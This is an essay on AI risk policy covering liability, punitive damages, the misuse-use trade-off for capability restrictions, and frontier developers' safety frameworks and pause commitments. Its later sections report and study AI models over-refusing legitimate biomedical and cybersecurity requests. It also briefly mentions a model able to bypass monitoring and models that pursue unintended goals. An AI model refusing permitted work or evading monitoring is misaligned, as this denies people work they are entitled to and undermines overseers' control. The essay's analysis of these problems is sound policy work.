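The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this reasoning into advice for regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He had criticised broad versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against possible harms without waiting for proof. He argued that precautions create risks of their own, so a principle that forbids every serious risk would forbid the precautions too. His narrower principle applies to irreversible harm. Regulators who expect to learn more should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy shares later at a fixed price.

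Waiting may cause irreversible losses too. If delaying a model's release by a year also delays a lifesaving treatment by a year, some patients will die waiting for it. The OECD notes that a policy's benefits and costs may both be irreversible. Costs are irreversible when, for example, money is spent on equipment that has only one use. Sunstein recognised this problem, so his principle calls for a comparison rather than an automatic delay.

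In the example, waiting permanently loses the developer an expected benefit of 9 from the first period, but it is still better overall by 6. If delay also caused a further permanent loss worth more than 6, immediate release would again be better.

The comparison is easier when the possible harms are very unequal in size. A year's delay means losing a year of benefits, plus whatever follows from having them late, while a catastrophe that destroyed a society would deprive it of the benefits of every later year. In most decisions about AI models the harms are closer in size, and the answer depends on how likely the model is to cause harm and how much people would learn during the delay.

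### Making the injurer pay

Liability applies after harm occurs, but it can also prevent harm. If a company expects to pay the full cost of its accidents, it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would avert. No regulator needs to work out which precautions those are.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether society should control a risk through lawsuits or through safety rules:

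- whether private parties or public authorities know more about the risky activity;
- whether injurers might be unable to pay for all the harm they cause;
- whether injurers might escape suit;
- what it costs to administer each system.

Liability often has an advantage over regulation because a company may know of precautions that would not occur to a regulator. It also tends to cost less to administer, since courts act only when somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to watch careful and careless companies alike. But if injurers cannot pay, or if nobody is likely to sue them, the threat of a lawsuit does less to deter them and the case for regulation is stronger.

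Shavell thought that existing practice broadly followed this pattern. Ordinary accidents were left mainly to the courts, while serious hazards to health or the environment were regulated much more. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he concluded that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and liability gives injurers too little incentive to take care when they might not be sued or could not pay in full.

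AI developers usually know more about their models than outsiders do, which is a reason to make them liable for harm. But liability can't make a developer pay more than it owns. If a developer with $10 billion in assets has a model with a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. The developer's expected payment is only 1 percent of its assets, or $100 million a year. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to about $100 million a year to remove the risk, although the expected harm is 100 times as much.

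If the possible harm doubled to $2 trillion, the developer's expected payment would stay the same. An article in the magazine Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills one million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to avoid making the potential harm even greater.

The chance that the developer will never be sued weakens the incentive further. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn which model the attacker consulted or whether its advice made a difference. If victims could prove the connection only half the time, the developer's expected payment would fall to $50 million a year.

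Compulsory insurance would only partly help. If the law required the developer to carry $50 billion of cover, $60 billion would be at stake and the expected payment would rise to $600 million a year. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's precautions and charge more if they were poor. But $600 million is only 6 percent of the expected harm, and no payment can compensate people who have died. Insurance also relies on spreading losses across many customers and years, which is difficult when a single event could exhaust the insurer's reserves.

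### Attackers who expect to die

Punishment is limited in a similar way. A court can take a murderer's property and freedom, but it can add little more punishment for the thousandth victim. An attacker who plans to die expects to lose nothing in court, and a court may have no power over a foreign government that sponsors an attack. Such attackers cannot pay for the harm and victims may never be able to sue them, so both of Shavell's reasons for regulation apply fully.

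The law can still deter people around the attacker, such as suppliers and accomplices who want to live and stay out of prison. It can also put pressure on the developer whose model the attacker used. One argument for making developers liable for misuse is that they are easier to find than terrorists and have more to lose. However, the harm may still far exceed the developer's assets.

### Punitive damages for near misses

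Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, proposes a way around that problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible, and which American liability law cannot handle. He would therefore make developers pay for part of the risk before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages (payments on top of compensation).

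His proposal applies when an AI system causes harm that the developer can afford to compensate, and the incident is related to a risk of something far worse. The court would order compensation for the actual harm and add punitive damages for the larger risk. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is to make developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

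Suppose a weakness in a developer's system has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $1 billion a year. The same weakness also causes a smaller incident about once every ten years, with damage of $50 million. To charge the developer an average of $1 billion a year for the catastrophic risk, the court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages to the compensation for each smaller incident. In this example, whose numbers are again invented, the punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation.

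American courts could not easily make such an award today. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his argument, identifies two gaps in current law: victims must prove that the developer was negligent, and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. He favours strict liability, which would not require proof of negligence, and more freedom for courts to award punitive damages.

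The award might also be more than the developer could pay. In the example, $10 billion would bankrupt a company with $10 billion in assets, so a company with less would again face too weak an incentive. Weil's proposal partly addresses this with insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of his February 2026 talk at Harvard College (2026).

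Courts would also need an estimate of how likely the catastrophe was. If an expert in the example put the yearly chance at 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the punitive damages would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. Experts on AI could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten about an event with no precedent. Weil hopes technical safety researchers can lay the groundwork for better estimates.

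Some catastrophes may happen without smaller incidents before them. Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks when warning shots are unlikely. A warning shot also has to harm somebody before it can lead to a lawsuit. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 might qualify, since it had an identifiable victim and pointed to a risk larger than that victim's losses. A laboratory test that reveals dangerous biological knowledge would not qualify, because nobody has been harmed.

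Developers might also respond by preventing the small incidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, they could train a model to avoid minor failures that lead to lawsuits while leaving a rarer and more dangerous one in place. The public would then lose the warnings that small incidents provide, while most of the catastrophic risk would remain. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen. He proposes making damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that a developer would pay more if precautions against the small harm would also greatly reduce the catastrophic risk, and less if they would do little to reduce it.

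That adjustment requires courts to estimate another quantity that nobody has measured. Developers would also still have a reason to hide near misses, since each one could cost them billions of dollars. Anthropic searched its records after the Hugging Face breach, but under Weil's proposal a company might prefer not to, unless the law also rewarded disclosure or severely punished concealment.

Liability also doesn't cover every way a developer can raise the risk. A company that releases a more capable model may push its rivals to move faster and take less care. Weil thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to make the first company pay for what its rivals then do.

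For such reasons, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as mainly a "gap-filler" until governments introduce meaningful regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because he thinks liability addresses the main policy problem most directly. His case is strongest for risks that produce frequent, traceable incidents before anything catastrophic happens. It is much weaker for a biological attack by someone who expects to die, using a model that has never been involved in a smaller attack. There would have been no earlier lawsuit to change the developer's incentives, and suing after the attack could not deter the attacker or repair most of the damage.

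## When restricting an AI capability is worth its cost

When neither repairs nor lawsuits would deal with most of the damage, a developer or a government can try to keep the dangerous capability away from attackers. This usually also takes it away from legitimate users, who tend to far outnumber the attackers. Anderljung and Hazell propose a way to compare the harm a restriction averts with the legitimate use it prevents. Their framework covers only misuse, which they define as intentional, so it excludes accidents.

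### Early and late interventions

People can intervene at any stage of the misuse chain, from the attacker's capabilities to the response.

A developer can restrict a capability by training a model to perform badly at dangerous tasks, filtering what users ask and what the model answers, or checking customers against lists of known scammers. Governments can restrict the resources needed to build models, as the United States did in October 2022 when it limited exports of AI chips to China. They can also restrict the other things an attacker needs. A toxin's design does no damage until somebody makes the toxin, and export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention cover chemicals and their ingredients much more than information about them.

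Once misuse has begun, social networks can label AI-written propaganda and slow its spread, and they can check uploads against a database of known abuse images. Security teams can use AI to find and fix the software flaws that attackers are looking for.

Responses to a harm include punishment, which can apply even to a failed attempt, and changes to rules. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 1,001 comments and submitted them to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them a model had written them. Partly because of this episode, the federal government's comment website later added tests to block automated submissions.

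Anderljung and Hazell ordinarily prefer to intervene at the later stages because people know more by then. Someone who asks a model how best to hack a network may be a criminal or may be responsible for protecting it, and the developer sees only the question. After a break-in, investigators can find out whose network it was and whether the owner had agreed to a test. A capability restriction applies before most of these facts exist, so it tends to stop many legitimate users. Society still restricts some capabilities in advance. Commercial drones come with digital boundaries that keep them out of certain areas, and international treaties prohibit even the possession of chemical and biological weapons.

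More information doesn't always reveal what someone intends, though. In September 2026 Anthropic described a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with its Claude models over several weeks while planning work on bird flu, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. The work could have helped scientists recognise a pandemic strain that arose naturally, or helped someone create one. Anthropic said it could not always tell weapons research from medical research in its biology cases, and it blocked the activity without waiting for certainty, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*.

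### The misuse-use trade-off

Anderljung and Hazell express the balance between harm averted and use prevented as a product:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm per misuse ÷ average benefit per use)

The Targetedness Ratio compares how strongly the restriction affects each:

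Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

"Effect" here means the fraction of the harm or benefit that a restriction removes when it is triggered. A refusal removes all the benefit of an answer, while switching to a weaker model may remove only part of it.

The formula simplifies to the harm averted divided by the benefit lost. A result above 1 means the restriction does more good than harm, not counting what it costs to build and run.

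The paper also defines targetedness in words, as the percentage decrease in use value divided by the percentage decrease in harm, which is the inverse of its equation. The equation must be the intended version, because Anderljung and Hazell treat a high ratio as desirable, and the verbal definition would give better-targeted restrictions lower scores.

The two cases below use invented numbers. Both assume the restriction affects the misuses and legitimate uses it catches equally, and the dollar totals assume it blocks them completely.

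| | Costly misuse, precise filter | Cheap misuse, crude filter |
|---|---|---|
| Misuses | 1,000 at $1 million each | 10,000 at $500 each |
| Legitimate uses | 1 million at $100 each | 1 million at $100 each |
| Value Ratio | 10 | 0.05 |
| Misuses caught | 80% | 60% |
| Uses caught by mistake | 1% | 20% |
| Targetedness Ratio | 80 | 3 |
| Misuse-Use Tradeoff | 800 | 0.15 |
| Harm averted | $800 million | $3 million |
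| Benefit lost | $1 million | $20 million |

The precise filter blocks 10,000 legitimate uses to stop 800 misuses, so more than nine in ten of the uses it blocks are legitimate. It is still clearly worth having. Even the crude filter would score 30 against the more harmful misuse, so a developer that fears a catastrophe may accept many false alarms. The precise filter would also be worth using against the less harmful misuse, where it would score 4.

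In practice, the benefits and harms are harder to count because they extend beyond the people directly involved. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that internet users would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in filtering it, which would make email less useful to everyone. But a restriction that shuts out academics reduces society's ability to find faults in the models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a later example of this problem. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model.

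### How concentration enters, and the conditions for restriction

The formula contains only counts and averages, so the concentration of damage in a few misuses has no direct effect on the score. A thousand misuses that each cost $1 million give the same score as one that costs $1 billion and 999 that do no damage.

Whether a harm can be countered after it begins matters because Anderljung and Hazell add a separate condition, that interventions at the other stages are insufficient. Suppose the costly misuse in the table is fraud, and banks would prevent 99.9 percent of the losses anyway. That leaves the filter to address an average of $1,000 in harm per misuse, and the score falls from 800 to 0.8. If a single attack does all the damage, later measures may prevent very little of it and the score stays close to 800. The formula should therefore use a harm figure close to Karnofsky's damage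 potential. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of nuclear weapons. Defending against them is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to limit who has them.

They also look for large harm, in either of two senses. The harm may be large compared with the benefits, as with DeepNude, an app that removed clothing from photographs of people. It is no loss if a restriction destroys the value of such a product. Or the harm may be large in absolute terms even though the benefits are larger, as with drug-discovery software that could also design poisons. It then makes sense to spend heavily on a precise restriction that preserves the benefits.

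The remaining condition is that a targeted restriction exists. A developer can often improve targeting by judging a user's behaviour over many requests, since one odd question is weak evidence of misuse. Anderljung and Hazell write that such methods work best when few people know the details, much as tax authorities don't publish exactly how they detect fraud. But this secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell why a model has refused a harmless request.

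The paper's abstract joins the three conditions with "and", but its main text treats them as factors that make restriction more likely to be warranted. The main text's looser reading seems better, because if nearly every use of a product is a misuse, restricting it is reasonable even when later measures would also help.

### Toxins, images and spear phishing

Toxin design comes closest to meeting all three conditions. In 2021, two researchers altered MegaSyn, software that proposes drug molecules and normally penalises those it predicts to be toxic, to search for toxic ones instead. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be more lethal than known chemical weapons such as the nerve agent VX. An attacker could choose among so many targets that defence is difficult, and the harm could be severe.

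The owner of such software could also impose a targeted restriction by running the software on its own servers, withholding molecules above a certain toxicity and approving exceptions for researchers who work on antidotes. However, the two researchers built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a skilled attacker might do the same. Anderljung and Hazell think reducing the number of people with the capability would still help. But in this case, their best example of restricting a capability, they expect controls outside AI, such as screening orders for chemical synthesis, to matter even more.

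The main difficulty in restricting harmful images is blocking them without also blocking legitimate requests. A filter might miss a request for gore worded as "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid" but block an innocent question about the breast stroke. Anderljung and Hazell expected such filters to block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. They preferred invisible marks that would help platforms recognise AI-generated images and label or remove them. That approach depends on platforms wanting to act, and the long spread of sexual deepfakes suggests that many were not motivated enough. The EU's eventual ban on undressing tools avoids much of the filtering problem, because an app made for that purpose has few legitimate uses.

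Spear phishing, in which a criminal tailors a deceptive message to one recipient, is the weakest case for restriction. A phishing message can look just like a marketing email, so a model that refused to write one would often refuse to write the other. Detecting AI-written text afterwards was no more precise when Anderljung and Hazell published their paper. An OpenAI classifier caught 26 percent of it and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing, and most AI-written text is not phishing anyway. Screening messages when they arrive looks promising. The recipient's email system can use a language model to flag suspicious messages, for instance when the sender's address closely resembles that of a known contact, without having to determine whether AI wrote them. Anderljung and Hazell left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more as the technology improved.

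### The cost to biologists and doctors

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while Anthropic improved the filter. In June, the company had written that the same underlying model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

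*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) measured some of what users lose when an AI capability is restricted. Fable 5 refused 17.4 percent of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and 20 percent of questions about published biomedical research. Given lists of symptoms from patients with rare diseases, it refused to suggest diagnoses in 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused almost none of these questions. With a plainer prompt, Fable 5 still refused about 91 percent of the rare-disease cases it had refused before.

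Anthropic's design was supposed to reduce such losses by passing blocked questions to a weaker model. If a legitimate user loses a quarter of an answer's value in that switch, but a misuse loses three quarters of its harm, the Targetedness Ratio is three times that of an outright refusal. But Okonkwo and colleagues, who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface, found no sign of a switch in any of their 1,945 refused items. They asked each question only once and could not establish what caused the refusals.

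They also contrast their results with Anthropic's report that safeguards affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Both can be true, because most people rarely ask about biology. The formula's averages also hide this difference, since a restriction may barely affect the average user and still make a model useless to one profession.

In August, Anthropic retrained the filter and reported that biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent in its own tests. If the new filter catches as much misuse as the old one, its Targetedness Ratio is more than six times as high. Anthropic said it had verified that the filter still generally responds to harmful requests, but did not include a rate in the announcement. Fable 5 continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists still could not use it for much of their work.

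In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher reported that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about removing human cells from patient samples to study the microbes. Four models with published weights answered it, as did the older Opus 5. This was a single question, but it illustrates a weakness in any such restriction, since a malicious user can switch models too.

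More refusals do not necessarily mean better protection. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models sets of three protein-design requests that differed mainly in the target: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a toxin or an even more tightly controlled organism. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Grok 4.20 was best at distinguishing the risk levels but ranked seventh for refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at distinguishing them, and no better at detecting the riskiest requests.

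Even this test measures targeting imperfectly, because it classifies requests by subject. One of the requests it rates as riskiest is for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, but such a protein might be the first step toward an antidote. A model that refuses this request gets credit for caution, even though it may have blocked someone working on a defense.

### The cost to security staff

Defenders of computer networks have the same problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made while defending live systems in an American competition. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of them, counting answers too vague to use as refusals. The refusal rate was 43.8 percent for system hardening (closing off ways into a system) and 34.3 percent for analysing malicious software.

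The models refused 21.8 percent of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers repeated the same tasks without the mention, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. The models may have learned to refuse requests that claim authorisation more often because attackers make the same claim. The study contains no real attacks, so it measures how refusals hinder defenders but not how much misuse refusals prevent.

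*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request partly by its offensive risk, its defensive benefit and how often legitimate users would make it. These are close to the quantities in the Value Ratio, and none requires guessing what a particular user intends.

Newer safeguards have moved in this direction. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop ways to exploit them. This change may help attackers as well as defenders. The original Fable 5's filters sent so many security tasks to Opus 4.8 that the two models performed similarly on them in Anthropic's evaluations, so legitimate users gained little from using Fable 5 for this work.

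### Vetted access

A company can verify a user's claim of permission before granting access, which a model cannot do. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". It gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects (those with both beneficial and harmful applications) but still blocks help with weapons.

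Vetting improves targeting by using facts that a single request does not contain, but it also shifts some of the burden onto people who cannot qualify. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026, only approved business customers in the United States could use it. They had to show a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse and limit access to approved staff in secure systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the company opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Academic laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. A capable scientist without a suitable institution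 may still be unable to get access.

Vetting takes time as well. Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that biology and chemistry researchers would remain limited to its Opus models while it worked with the US government on an access programme for stronger ones. The programme already had its first participants, but when Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic still said it expected to open general enrolment for scientists soon.

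Restricting data could affect fewer people than restricting models. In February 2026, more than 100 researchers proposed in the journal *Science* that governments limit access to a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data and leave most biological data open, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). They also asked governments to ensure the rules would not exclude researchers from poorer institutions or countries. Deciding which data to restrict is difficult. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers, said that no expert-backed framework yet identifies which datasets pose meaningful risks, which leaves some developers to decide for themselves which viral data to exclude from training.

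## How company frameworks and laws choose which risks to cover

Before a company restricts what its models will tell people about viruses or hacking, it has to decide that its safety framework should cover those subjects but not others, such as libel. Some companies publish their criteria for this decision, and legislators make a similar choice when they define the risks an AI law covers. Whether anyone could respond in time is one of several conditions the companies consider. California goes further by requiring the damage to arise from a single incident.

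### The companies' criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria, and Meta has four criteria. The Frontier Model Forum published a similar list in its survey of members' frameworks to describe the risks for which such frameworks are especially useful.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Meta (current framework) | Frontier Model Forum (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
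| Path to harm | Plausible: the company can identify a causal pathway | Plausible: a causal pathway, with at least one scenario the company can simulate | A credible pathway, even if the harm is unlikely |
| Measurement | Tests can closely track the potential for harm | No separate criterion | No separate criterion |
| Size | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage |
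| What AI adds | Net new: impossible as described with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and no frontier AI | Net new: impossible as described with existing tools and no general-purpose AI | More than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools |
| Time and repair | Instantaneous or irremediable | Instantaneous or irremediable | Instantaneous or potentially irreversible |

Meta has kept all four of its criteria from February 2025, and the only substantive change is to the baseline for net new risks. None of the three lists includes a criterion for whether most of the damage comes from one or a few incidents.

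Only OpenAI lists measurability as a separate requirement. A company can't set a useful threshold without some kind of test, but this requirement can exclude a risk for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked group to its "Research Categories", which it studies without defining High and Critical levels. It explained that much of the relevant expertise is classified, which prevents full study in the open, and that physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, are high. OpenAI still builds safeguards against requests for help with these weapons, but it has no nuclear threshold to trigger its rules on release and development, even though a nuclear explosion is about as sudden and irreparable as a harm can be.

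The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's framework covers only named, measurable threats that meet every criterion. A danger that nobody has named, or that nobody knows how to test for, would have no threshold, however large it was. Meta partly allows for such dangers, because its highest threshold can apply when releasing a model would introduce new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company can't adequately estimate. This helps only if someone at the company suspects the risk.

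### What counts as net new

A risk is net new if existing tools could not create it at the same scale, at the same cost or for the same actor. Even a nerve agent that governments have known how to make for decades qualifies if AI lets a novice make it.

Deciding which existing tools to compare a model with is difficult. Meta's first framework compared a model with existing tools and resources, and did not exclude other AI models. Its current framework excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison. OpenAI gives 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, as an example of a baseline.

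Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of success without AI, and each new model raises that chance by a tenth of its previous value. After ten releases, the chance is about 2.6 percent. A developer that compares each model only with the latest rival sees a small increase each time, but a comparison with a 2021 baseline shows that the chance has more than doubled. The Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep". It also points out that with a fixed baseline, a careful developer may have to hold back a model while others release equally dangerous ones with weaker safeguards.

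The baseline also affects how to read a company's claim that its model adds little risk. The claim may be true of that one model even if the industry as a whole has made an attack much easier.

### Why the lists are short

The Forum says that fast or irreversible risks often come without warning, which is close to the argument about concentrated damage. But the companies have other reasons for keeping their lists short.

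OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention. Meta wanted a framework it could implement, and its first version contrasted urgent outcomes with many theoretical risks that the technology might never present. The Forum adds that governments in different jurisdictions generally recognise these extreme risks, whereas views of other AI harms may vary by culture. Companies can therefore borrow methods from safety engineering without first resolving disagreements about values.

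A company may leave a risk out of its framework because it lacks a test for it, has too little evidence of a pathway to harm, or handles it under a different policy. Meta, for example, assigns gradual or partly remediable catastrophes to its other safety processes. A risk's absence from a framework therefore doesn't show that the company expects society to counter it later.

In practice the companies have converged. When the Forum surveyed its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) in June 2025, each covered at least two of the same three areas:

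- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- advanced cyberattacks;
- advanced autonomous behaviour, including AI systems that pursue unintended goals or rapidly improve themselves.

### How large the harm must be

The minimum size of harm varies much more than the list of subjects does. OpenAI's minimum is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same dollar figure but put the human toll at only "many individuals". The Forum's figure of tens of billions of dollars is about a tenth as large. Karnofsky's two figures, $10 billion and $100 billion, are in a similar range.

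For comparison, the Forum cites the National Risk Register, in which the British government classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. FEMA, America's emergency management agency, refers to "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption, without giving a number.

A chemical attack that killed 200 people would fall below both OpenAI's floor and the British one, though it would be among the worst terrorist attacks in American or British history. A company that ignored everything below its floor would therefore leave out serious harms. OpenAI's other policies cover smaller harms, and a model that could help with an attack above the floor could usually help with a smaller one too.

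Each floor also implies an exchange rate between lives and money. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 deaths and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI equates one death with about $100 million. The same calculation gives about £20 million for the British register, taking "tens of billions" as £20 billion. American regulators usually value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. By either standard, OpenAI's economic floor is high relative to its floor for deaths. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would fall well short of it but would meet the Forum's. OpenAI probably didn't choose its two figures to set an exchange rate, but they still make it harder for a purely economic catastrophe to qualify.

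### What High and Critical require

OpenAI defines two levels of capability for each risk category it tracks. High capability significantly increases the danger from existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability opens a new route with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work itself when connected to laboratory tools |
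| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

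Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must have suitable security while it develops the model. If the model has High cyber capability, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale, since a model that could bypass monitoring might undermine the company's control of every other risk. High self-improvement capability requires only stronger security, and OpenAI treats that level mainly as a sign that it should already have made progress on the investments needed for the Critical level.

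OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release the model. Controls applied on release day would come too late to prevent damage from earlier theft of the weights or from the model's own actions during a test. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, involved a model that was still unreleased.

OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" with a number. Staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, it considers a second report on how the harm could happen and how well each safeguard works. The report might claim, for example, that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitors would catch a malicious user in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access.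 The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The group also considers how much risk already comes from other developers' models. So although OpenAI uses a fixed date to help decide whether a risk is net new, its baseline for judging whether its own safeguards are good enough can shift when a rival releases a model.

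### Commitments to pause

OpenAI's earlier rules barred it from releasing any model above "medium risk", according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Since April 2025, it can release a model with High capability if it judges the safeguards sufficient. The earlier rating already took safeguards into account, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But OpenAI now relies more openly on judgement, where the old rule set a named limit on the remaining risk.

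A larger concession concerns rivals. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. The framework then sets three conditions:

- the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
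- OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly;
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

This resembles the escape clause that Karnofsky accepted for early voluntary commitments, and it makes sense where attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. However, the conditions may do little to restrain a company with a very careless rival. If safeguards were scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 90 and the rival at 20, the last condition would let OpenAI fall to 21. The first condition might not prevent that, because a second poorly protected model adds least to the overall risk when attackers can already get most of what they need from the rival's model.

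OpenAI's strongest promise to pause concerns Critical models. It said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When the framework came out, the critic ailabwatch noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards and controls were. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

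On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber capability, and on September 1 it confirmed this under the existing framework, according to its *Path to Astra*. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published between those dates, describes a partial pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did many other Astra workloads. Some Astra training and testing met the new security requirements and could go ahead.

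Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when its Critical standard counts as specified. By mid-August it had defined requirements for stricter isolation of risky workloads and wider monitoring, and it could argue that work meeting them no longer had to stop. Outsiders have little basis for checking that argument because the published framework doesn't describe Critical safeguards. OpenAI reported that the pause caused great expense and delayed its research, and estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

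OpenAI's rewrite of the framework, most of which dates from 2023, came as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was still applying the April 2025 version in late October, when it released GPT-6.1 Terra, another model at the Critical cyber level, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

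The next version may depend less on thresholds. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. Unlike an if-then commitment, the proposal would require developers to make a safety argument for every such run, even if tests had found nothing.

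In November, OpenAI also called on leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The proposal is not binding so far, but if other developers agreed to it, OpenAI would have less need for its own concession on rivals.

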